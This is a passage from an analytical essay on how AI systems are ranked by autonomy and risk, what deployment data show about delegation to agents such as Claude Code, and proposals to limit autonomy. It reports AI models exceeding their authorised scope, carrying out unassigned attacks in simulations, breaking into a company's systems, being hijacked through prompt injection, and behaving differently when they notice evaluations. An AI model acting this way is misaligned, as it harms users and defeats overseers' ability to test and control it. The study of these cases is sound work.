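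Adding more dimensions would not rank Claude and Waymo, because each already scores higher than the other on at least one. But it could undo the ranking of other pairs. Lassiter and Bent, for example, include learning and adaptation. If AlphaGo scored higher than Claude on that dimension because it improved by playing against itself, Claude's profile would no longer be higher than AlphaGo's.

Even a system with a clearly higher profile than another may not be riskier. The profiles leave out how often a system makes mistakes, how many copies are in use and who uses them. Doubts about users were one reason Bostrom declined to rank his types. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy only a loose proxy for a system's causal power, and say regulators would also need to analyse the sector in which people use the system.

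### One approval apart

Two agents at different levels of autonomy can pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues describe two agents that earn money: one works alone, at the observer level, and the other needs a single approval, at the approver level. A company that treats earning money without human help as a warning sign, as some AI companies have, would consider the second agent safer.

The approver-level agent is one level below the observer-level agent, but how much safer it is depends on how often its users refuse. Suppose each agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions. The observer-level agent carries out all 1,000. If users of the approver-level agent refuse 13.6 per cent of the time, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, it carries out 864. If they refuse 90 per cent of the time, it carries out 100.

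Agents on the same level can pose very different risks. One approver-level agent might ask the user before every payment, while another asks only when it needs a password. If both have access to a bank account, the second could empty it without asking.

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels to decide what to test. Testers could examine long-term planning more rigorously in agents at the approver and observer levels. They could focus on whether an agent asks for help at the right time if its user is a collaborator or consultant. This is a good use of the levels because an agent's failures depend partly on how its user is supposed to be involved.

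### What regulators and developers rank

According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, regulation of self-driving vehicles has typically followed a single scale of autonomy, with guidance for each level. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead uses tiers of risk, with stricter safeguards for higher tiers, and assigns most systems to a tier by their use. For example, software that screens job applicants is high-risk, while a spam filter is not. The Act also has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

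OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ranks models by dangerous capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the framework's three tracked areas as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model can reach a "High" or a "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before deploying one that reaches "High". The framework used to have "low" and "medium" levels too, but Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped distinguishing between them to concentrate on the top two.

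Autonomy has a smaller place in the framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "long-range autonomy" only as a research category, for abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI can therefore put a model in a high category before any customer has permission to use it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

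Feng and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds based on whether a model can autonomously complete certain long tasks, such as AI research. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 associated even "low-level autonomous capabilities" with much higher risk. Although these thresholds refer to autonomy, they measure capability, because they depend on what a model could do without help rather than on what people allow it to do.

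Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a model that could also break into computer networks, and a manager decides whether to reject each applicant. The AI Act would treat the system as high-risk because it is used in hiring. OpenAI's framework could put the model in a high category because of its hacking ability, which the employer never uses. A scale of autonomy would put the system fairly low because the manager makes the decisions. If the employer let the system reject applicants by itself, the system would move up the scale of autonomy but stay in the same category under the AI Act and OpenAI's framework.

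Each ranking method suits a different danger. Capability thresholds suit harms that could follow a model's theft, since a thief could remove any approval step. They do little for an applicant who faces unfair rejection, because the unfairness has nothing to do with the model's hacking ability. An autonomy level would show whether a manager has to make the decision, but not whether the manager reads the applications.

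OpenAI's scheme may not remain purely about capability. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework. That November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it judges its protections against a model's "capabilities and access". Access is closer to efficacy because it determines what a model can affect.

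### A more capable model in the same simulation

Ranking models by dangerous capability doesn't show how often they would use it. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assigned scope more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra is also the more capable attacker. In another AISI test, it broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The two results fit the idea that more capable models are riskier even without additional permissions.

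However, two models are too few to show that capability caused the difference, because OpenAI may also have trained them differently. The number of completed attacks also depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If two models each attempted an attack in 20 per cent of runs, but one always succeeded and the other succeeded a quarter of the time, they would complete attacks in 20 and 5 per cent of runs. The first would be more dangerous, even though both were equally likely to exceed their instructions.

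The results may not carry over to ordinary use either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the safeguards designed to block such attacks. According to the article, AISI's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, however, reports that in the company's own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's, because a model could break fewer rules overall and still attack more often in one kind of test. Fewer violations also don't necessarily mean less risk. A model that breaks the rules half as often as its predecessor, but does ten times as much damage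 each time, causes five times as much harm on average.

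## How much autonomy AI systems were given in practice (2022–2026)

The argument that demand turns tools into agents is a prediction about what people will do, and since 2022 there have been products to test it on. Autonomy could rise because developers add permissions, agent products replace tools, users delegate more, or systems exceed their scope. Product announcements are the best evidence of changes in permissions, but they provide little evidence of delegation. To study that, researchers need records of what users did.

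### From chatbot to computer user

ChatGPT could only write replies when OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that a language model can write useful instructions, but another process has to follow them. The user usually filled that role, reading the reply and deciding what to do with it.

Plugins, which OpenAI began releasing on 23 March 2023, connected the model to other programs. OpenAI ran two itself. One was a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms, so it could look up a flight but not book one. The other ran code that the model had written, in a sealed environment without internet access. Companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable supplied more, and some of these could act for the user, for example by ordering food. The user chose which plugins to switch on, and the model decided when to call them. Of Parasuraman and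 colleagues' four functions, the browser automated only gathering information, while a plugin that placed an order also automated the last, carrying out the action.

OpenAI gave demand as a reason for adding plugins to ChatGPT, writing that users had asked for them since its launch and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. This supports the demand argument, although a company has an interest in saying that its customers asked for its new product. Some of those users may also have wanted only a better-informed tool, such as one that could report this week's news, rather than a program that acts. OpenAI started with a small number of users, partly because its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions.

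On 6 November 2023, OpenAI let people build custom versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) describes them as combining instructions, extra knowledge and skills for tasks such as teaching the rules of a board game. Builders could also connect them to outside services. Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* describes a demonstration in which a custom GPT scanned an employee's calendar for conflicts and then automatically sent a message about one. One person could now set up actions that a chatbot would later take for others. OpenAI said that such systems would eventually take on real tasks as "agents", and that it wanted to approach this in small steps.

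Plugins and custom GPTs could act only through connections that someone had built for them. Operator, which OpenAI released on 23 January 2025, did not need them. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how it could look at pages, type, click and scroll in its own browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) adds that the company had used reinforcement learning to train the underlying model to work with the buttons and menus people see on a screen. Operator could therefore try to use almost any website and to submit forms, which the 2023 browser could not do.

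According to Capacity Media's *OpenAI unveils Operator*, OpenAI's Operator agent asked the user for approval before finalising a significant action, and users could take over to enter sensitive information. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Operator was at level 5 for significant actions and level 7 or above for the clicks in between.

This time, the stated reasons had less to do with user requests. Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently" and expected them to make people more productive and creative. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described AI firms as racing to move their systems beyond the chat box, and noted that the demonstrations, such as ordering groceries, involved tasks that were already easy without an agent. OpenAI was already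 planning agents in mid-2024, so competition and its own plans probably explain Operator at least as well as customer demand does.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode", which users select from a menu. In the 32 months since its launch, ChatGPT had gone from writing replies to operating websites. OpenAI kept the chatbot as well, and people could still use it without ever selecting agent mode.

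Coding agents have received even broader permissions. By July 2026, OpenAI's Codex had an "Auto-review" mode and a "Full Access" mode. The testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Codex with malicious instructions hidden in material it would read. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and paid for the tests, reports that 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded in Auto-review and 19.03 per cent in Full Access. Both modes used the same model, so the difference came from its permissions and the checks on them.

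### How automatic approval became the default

Anthropic moved auto mode, a permission setting in Claude Code, from experiment to default in less than six months. It introduced the mode as a research preview in March 2026 and recommended using it in isolated environments, because the model that reviews the agent's actions might let some risky ones through. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

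Many users had already been removing the approval steps themselves. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of the prompts, were moving toward switching off the checks altogether.

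The demand argument fits this case well. Users found approval burdensome and worked around it, and then the developer made a less burdensome arrangement standard. Anthropic also reports that among its business customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the most productive programmers may have adopted the mode first, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

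The new default gives agents more autonomy in some sessions and less in others. If 25 of 100 sessions ran in bypass mode and 75 with manual approval, and all 100 switched to auto mode, the number in which no person approves individual actions would rise from 25 to 100, while the number with no review of any kind would fall from 25 to zero. Auto mode also sets aside any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

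Other developers have required human approval for the most important steps. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own configuration could alter its permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. We can't tell from one platform how common such limits are, but this one still used them in November 2026, when automatic approval was widely available.

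### One turn in a thousand

Users might not use the permissions available to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of what they do, based on millions of interactions. Its records from Claude Code cover whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use mainly for programming. Its records from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, cover thousands of customers, but only one tool call at a time, meaning a single action such as running a command or sending a message.

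Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

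The typical use of the product hardly changed, while a small number of users let it run for much longer. Users' behaviour could still have changed without affecting the typical turn, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and new users tend to supervise more closely. In an invented example, half of all turns come from experienced users, who let 10 per cent of their turns run for over five minutes, and half come from new users, who let 2 per cent run that long. Overall, 6 per cent of turns are long. If more new users join, so that experienced users account for only a quarter of turns, and experienced users now let 18 per cent of their turns run long, the overall figure is still 6 per cent.

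Anthropic also offers the arrival of new users as one explanation for the decline after mid-January. Another is that people returned from holidays and replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation has been tested separately, and both concern who was using the product and for what, rather than how much any one person trusted it.

Time is also a rough measure of autonomy. One of Anthropic's models has a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which could shorten a 45-minute turn to about 18 minutes without giving the user any more control. Some long turns may have been long only because something had gone wrong, since slow, hanging or excessive work accounted for 17 per cent of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled.

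Harder tasks are another possible reason for longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The average session's estimated value, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27 per cent. People were giving the agent bigger jobs, and more of those jobs could affect systems that were already running. An agent can take on a bigger job without being given any new permissions.

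The same study estimated that, on average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per prompt overall, around eight when the user kept control of the details and around 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

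These are averages over seven months, so they don't establish whether people handed over more decisions over time. The study also leaves out sessions that ran without a user present. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and agents presumably have the most autonomy in them.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code's users seem to delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions.

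Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise an agent as they come to trust it. Beginners approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but two other explanations could account for part of the pattern.

The first is the default setting. When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. Some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but needed time to find the setting, in which case their trust didn't grow.

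People who reach 750 sessions may also never have been typical beginners. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, then 15 of the 35 remaining users, or about 43 per cent, use automatic approval. The rate has more than doubled, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Following the same people over time would separate this effect from growing trust, but the published curve groups sessions by how experienced the account was.

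The rise in interruptions is also small compared with the number of approvals it would have to replace. A typical session has about four turns of ten actions each. A user who interrupts 5 per cent of turns does so about once every five sessions, and at 9 per cent about once every three. In a session with full automatic approval, about 40 actions run without the user's approval. The user could still be supervising well if they watch and interrupt at the right moments. But the interruption rates cover all of a group's sessions, so they don't show whether the people who stopped approving actions are the ones who interrupt more.

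Users also interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 7 per cent of cases, users had received enough help to continue by themselves.

The records from other companies' products show a similar pattern. Humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

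The agent itself also affects how much say people have. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of the stops that Anthropic sampled, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. Agents at the middle levels of Feng and colleagues' scale need to judge when to ask in this way. These figures don't show whether Claude Code asked the right questions, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily.

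The trend was different among Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct. If so, the agent gained autonomy by performing better, and the drop in interventions does not indicate carelessness.

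### How risky the actions were

To find out whether people give agents autonomy in dangerous work, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from the API for risk and autonomy on scales of 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would do no harm, and 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. A high autonomy score means the agent appeared to be working independently rather than following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores within each group. It did not publish an overall average. The groups below are among those it picked out for high risk or high autonomy.

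| Kind of action | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

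Autonomy and risk don't rise together in this list. An agent that checks whether a server is running can work alone all day with little risk, while an agent that handles medical records does sensitive work even if it follows instructions closely. Few groups scored high on both. The most alarming of these, in the first row, may be mostly security tests, since Anthropic believes many of the apparent thefts were evaluations.

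The scores are better for comparing actions than for judging how dangerous any of them is. Claude assigned them using its general judgement instead of fixed criteria, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying records. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, so a mean of 2.2 might understate the risk of real trades or overstate the risk of simulated ones.

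Agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80 per cent of tool calls, and 73 per cent of calls seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible. However, Anthropic warns that reassuring averages can hide a few much riskier uses.

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this finding, because slightly more than half of the calls were for something else. The sample also favours programming, since an agent that edits 50 files counts 50 times while one that sends a single important email counts once.

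All these figures come only from Anthropic's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Some agents that looked independent may not have been, because customers might have had someone review the agents' work later, in a part of the product that Anthropic can't see.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they have in practice. If that is right, people could give models much more autonomy just by changing their settings or habits, even if the models did not improve.

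The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers from this that something besides capability contributed, such as growing trust or product improvements. But users don't all switch to a new model on release day or immediately discover what it can do, so better models could also produce a gradual rise.

Anthropic also compares its data with estimates from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9 per cent of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, and most were far shorter.

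The two numbers measure different things, as Anthropic says. METR's five hours is how long a person would need for the task, and 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent might finish five hours of human work in 20 minutes, so a 42-minute turn could involve a task that would take a person more than five hours. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences. Its estimate therefore measures capability and would not change if users approved every command.

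The success rate matters too, because few people would hand over work that fails half the time. As a rough illustration, suppose that each extra minute of a task adds the same risk of failure. If the success rate is 50 per cent for a five-hour task, then for a task that takes a person *t* hours it is

0.5^(*t*/5).

A user who wants 95 per cent of tasks to succeed should then hand over only tasks of up to about 22 minutes. For 99 per cent, the limit is just over four minutes. Some of the apparent overhang may therefore be sensible caution. How much overhang remains after allowing for that caution depends on how much harm failures do and how easily the user can notice them. In programming, people can often run the code to see whether it works, which makes it less risky to give an agent a task that it might fail.

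An overhang can also be deliberate, as it was for ExxonMobil's data-repair system. Anthropic's evidence makes it likely that many users could safely delegate more programming work than they do, especially since its own staff got better results with fewer interventions. The evidence doesn't show how much more, and little of it bears on medicine or law, where checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

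### What developers say about their own supervision

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers experienced in using agents about how they supervised them. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. Counting approvals would miss much of this supervision. But the developers wanted supervision to be efficient rather than perfect, and some believed that passing tests guaranteed the code was correct.

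Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026). Their results support both the hopeful and the worrying interpretations of Anthropic's data. In the survey, 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, which is consistent with active monitoring. But 40.2 per cent also said they let agents run with little monitoring, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described generating code without reading it, then testing and shipping it.

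Of the same people surveyed, 61.7 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent would never give it full administrative control of a computer. People can therefore delegate more routine work without delegating everything. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a user who clicks "yes" 50 times may just be tired. The demand argument has the same problem, because those clicks can be mistaken for a wish for more autonomy.

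Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and compared how carefully they checked an agent's code with how carefully they checked its actions. The distinction matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that was not significant.

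Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy took more care in other ways, as would be expected if experienced users replaced approvals with better supervision. They tended to approve actions less carefully when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20 per cent of the whole sample logged or audited what agents did. However, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, a form of supervision that the comparison of safeguards may not fully capture.

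Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

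Wu and colleagues also found that autonomy depended much more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.1 per cent for differences between activities such as testing and planning. The average autonomy of coding agents could therefore rise just because developers who delegate more do a larger share of the work. When developers were asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with firmer limits, more visible actions or actions that people can undo. These developers want agents to do more, but only with such safeguards, so it would be too simple to say that they prefer outcomes to advice.

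Surveys like these rely on self-reports, and most people probably like to think of themselves as careful. Wu and colleagues also recruited volunteers and discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, many because respondents had finished suspiciously quickly. They had planned to use Feng and colleagues' five levels, but early participants found these hard to interpret, so the final survey used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Its results can't be translated directly into the five levels.

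### Agents alongside tools

The evidence that agents are spreading is stronger than the evidence that they are replacing tools. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31 per cent of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59 per cent in April 2026. The second survey was smaller and may have reached a different mix of people, but the increase is large. Outside programming, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published that August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

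Neither survey measures how much work agents do or how much they may do without approval. A company that expands its use of an agent that needs approval at every step counts the same in McKinsey's figures as one whose agent works alone overnight. The 2025 AI Agent Index can't fill this gap, because Staufer and colleagues left out systems with low autonomy scores. Their list shows that products with higher autonomy are on the market, but not what share of the market the excluded tools hold.

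All the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey used agents, and 54.5 per cent also listed conversational AI for coding among the products they used most. Many still did some tasks without an agent, 59 per cent because that was faster or easier and 51 per cent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. These people used agents in addition to tools. Finding out whether agents are replacing tools would require measuring the share of work done with each, repeatedly over several years.

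### Systems that exceed their scope

Autonomy can also increase without anyone granting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised, and that the company suspended access until it had added safeguards. This is one company's account of one model, and it gives no rate of such incidents, so it can't show whether they are becoming more common. But it gives firms a reason to keep some of the deployment overhang, because users who grant a system more freedom may get more autonomy than they agreed to.

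## Attempts to keep AI systems at lower levels of autonomy (2025–2026)

If AI systems can't remain tools, anyone who keeps one at a low level of autonomy can be expected to lose users to less cautious rivals or eventually give up. Since 2025, researchers have proposed ways to avoid that outcome, and developers and governments have tried setting limits. A limit is most likely to last if it reduces what people gain by removing human involvement. Other limits leave that incentive in place but block one route to greater autonomy, such as new permissions, and some only delay the increase.

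### A system that explains but doesn't act

Karnofsky first sketched his tool in a few lines of code in an email. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a research plan. They call their proposed system Scientist AI because it would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing any goal in it. Drexler also wanted to avoid a general agent, but the AI services he proposed could act.

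Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the data make one theory 90 per cent probable, and on that theory a new drug never damages the liver. On the only other theory, which is 10 per cent probable, the drug damages the liver in half of patients. The system would put a patient's risk at

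(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

A system that simply adopted the likelier theory would report no risk at all.

Developers would train Scientist AI toward a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring it closer to that solution and so make it safer. They cite experiments in which current models became more prone to deception with more training. But their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power. A real system would only approximate the probabilities, and a badly wrong estimate of a drug's risk could hurt people even if the system had no goals.

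They also respond to some of the old objections to tool AI. Yudkowsky doubted that a readable summary could convey a huge calculation, so they would let the user, or another AI, ask for the justification of each step. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election forecast that sways voters, the system could predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist. A prediction that a patient will die could then not be counted as correct merely because the patient read it and despaired. This makes some forecasts less useful, though. A forecast that a motorway will be empty is little help to fifty million drivers unless it accounts for how they will respond to it.

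Bengio and colleagues don't think science requires an agent either. The system's probabilities would show which experiment best distinguishes the remaining theories, and people could run that experiment. As with the antibiotic tests, the drawback is having to wait for people to do it.

### When users supply the missing step

A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, doing it and reporting the result. Tallinn described nearly the same loop to Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, expect that some people would do it for military or economic purposes, and would rely on technical safeguards, security and law to stop them. The design itself deals with systems that develop their own goals, but not with the demand for agents.

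They accept much of the demand argument and expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope governments will agree on limits more easily if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits.

Scientist AI would reduce the incentive to build agents only to the extent that it raised earnings from tools more than earnings from agents. In a hypothetical case, a company earns $100 million from an agent and $40 million from a tool, so a ban on the agent works only if the expected penalty exceeds $60 million. If Scientist AI raises the tool's earnings to $80 million, the expected penalty has to exceed only $20 million. But if the agent can also consult Scientist AI, and this raises its earnings to $120 million, the expected penalty has to exceed $40 million.

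Another proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 110 actions. A person could review only those 110, which would make human oversight far cheaper. But a company could also leave them blocked and employ no reviewers, since on average only one harmful action would get through for every 100,000 proposed. Because the guardrail would make autonomous agents safer, it might lead companies to deploy more of them.

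### Aguirre's limits on a combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to prevent any one system from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, because such a system could replace people instead of assisting them. Developers could still build systems that are strong in one or two of these. A self-driving car would be acceptable because it only drives, and so would a highly intelligent chatbot that left every action to its user.

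Restricting only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability is better than restricting autonomy alone, since it leaves out spam filters and thermostats. It would also rule out the product that the demand argument predicts, a general agent that does whatever its owner wants. But coding agents are becoming more general, capable and autonomous in small steps, so regulators would have to decide where "high" begins on each dimension.

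Aguirre would enforce the limits partly by capping computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. He suggests caps of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A computer running at the second cap would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Companies would have to report how much computing they use, and security features in the chips could help governments enforce the caps.

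A cap of this kind keeps capability from growing only while methods stay the same. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a model at the cap could do what would have required 32 times as much computation at the start. The cap also wouldn't stop the owner of a smaller model from letting it run unsupervised.

His other main measure would make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. A company that has to bear the whole loss, like the insurance firm, has more reason to keep its reviewers. This incentive is weaker for disasters that would cost more than the company's assets.

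Aguirre believes that powerful tools could deliver most of what people want from AI. If he is wrong, the caps would do serious harm. For example, a general agent might find a cure for a disease years before researchers with tools do, and some patients would die because the caps delayed it.

### A certificate for each agent

Feng and colleagues, whose five levels describe the user's role, propose a more modest control called an autonomy certificate. This digital document would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and other developers and agents could read it before working with that agent. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, METR or a private company, would issue it.

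To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, in which a company argues that a system is safe for a given use. The issuer would grant the certificate if its tests confirmed the autonomy case. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the argument.

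The certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and lapses if any of them changes. For example, it would lapse if the developer gave the agent a tool that edits databases or moved the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then apply again, although a minor change might get a quick review.

A developer could raise an agent's autonomy by adding two sentences to its instructions. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, that model, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's guide suggests prompts that tell it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive. If adding such a prompt voids the certificate, developers will have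 to renew it constantly, but if it doesn't, the certificate won't mean much.

Testing also has limits. If an agent exceeds its certified level in one task out of 1,000, a test of 300 tasks has only about a 26 per cent chance of catching it. The agent may also behave differently during a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

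Certificates could slow the growth of permissions if customers or the law required them, since every extension would need outside approval. They would do little about delegation, because an agent whose user approves everything unread keeps its certificate as long as its design hasn't changed. A voluntary certificate also wouldn't change the incentive to remove human involvement, unless buyers or insurers pay more for certified agents.

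### A pledge that depended on competitors

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

This supports premise 3 of the demand argument, that whoever accepts fewer restraints gains an advantage, or at least shows that a leading company believed it. The pledge was about developing more capable models rather than letting existing ones act without approval, so it is weaker evidence about whether customers want agents.

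The revised rule requires a company to pause only while it has a significant lead, when pausing would do little harm to its competitive position. At most one developer can have such a lead at any time, so if they all adopted the rule, no more than one would have to pause at a time, and only until a rival caught up. Across the whole industry, the rule can do little more than cause a delay.

### Eleven days without tools

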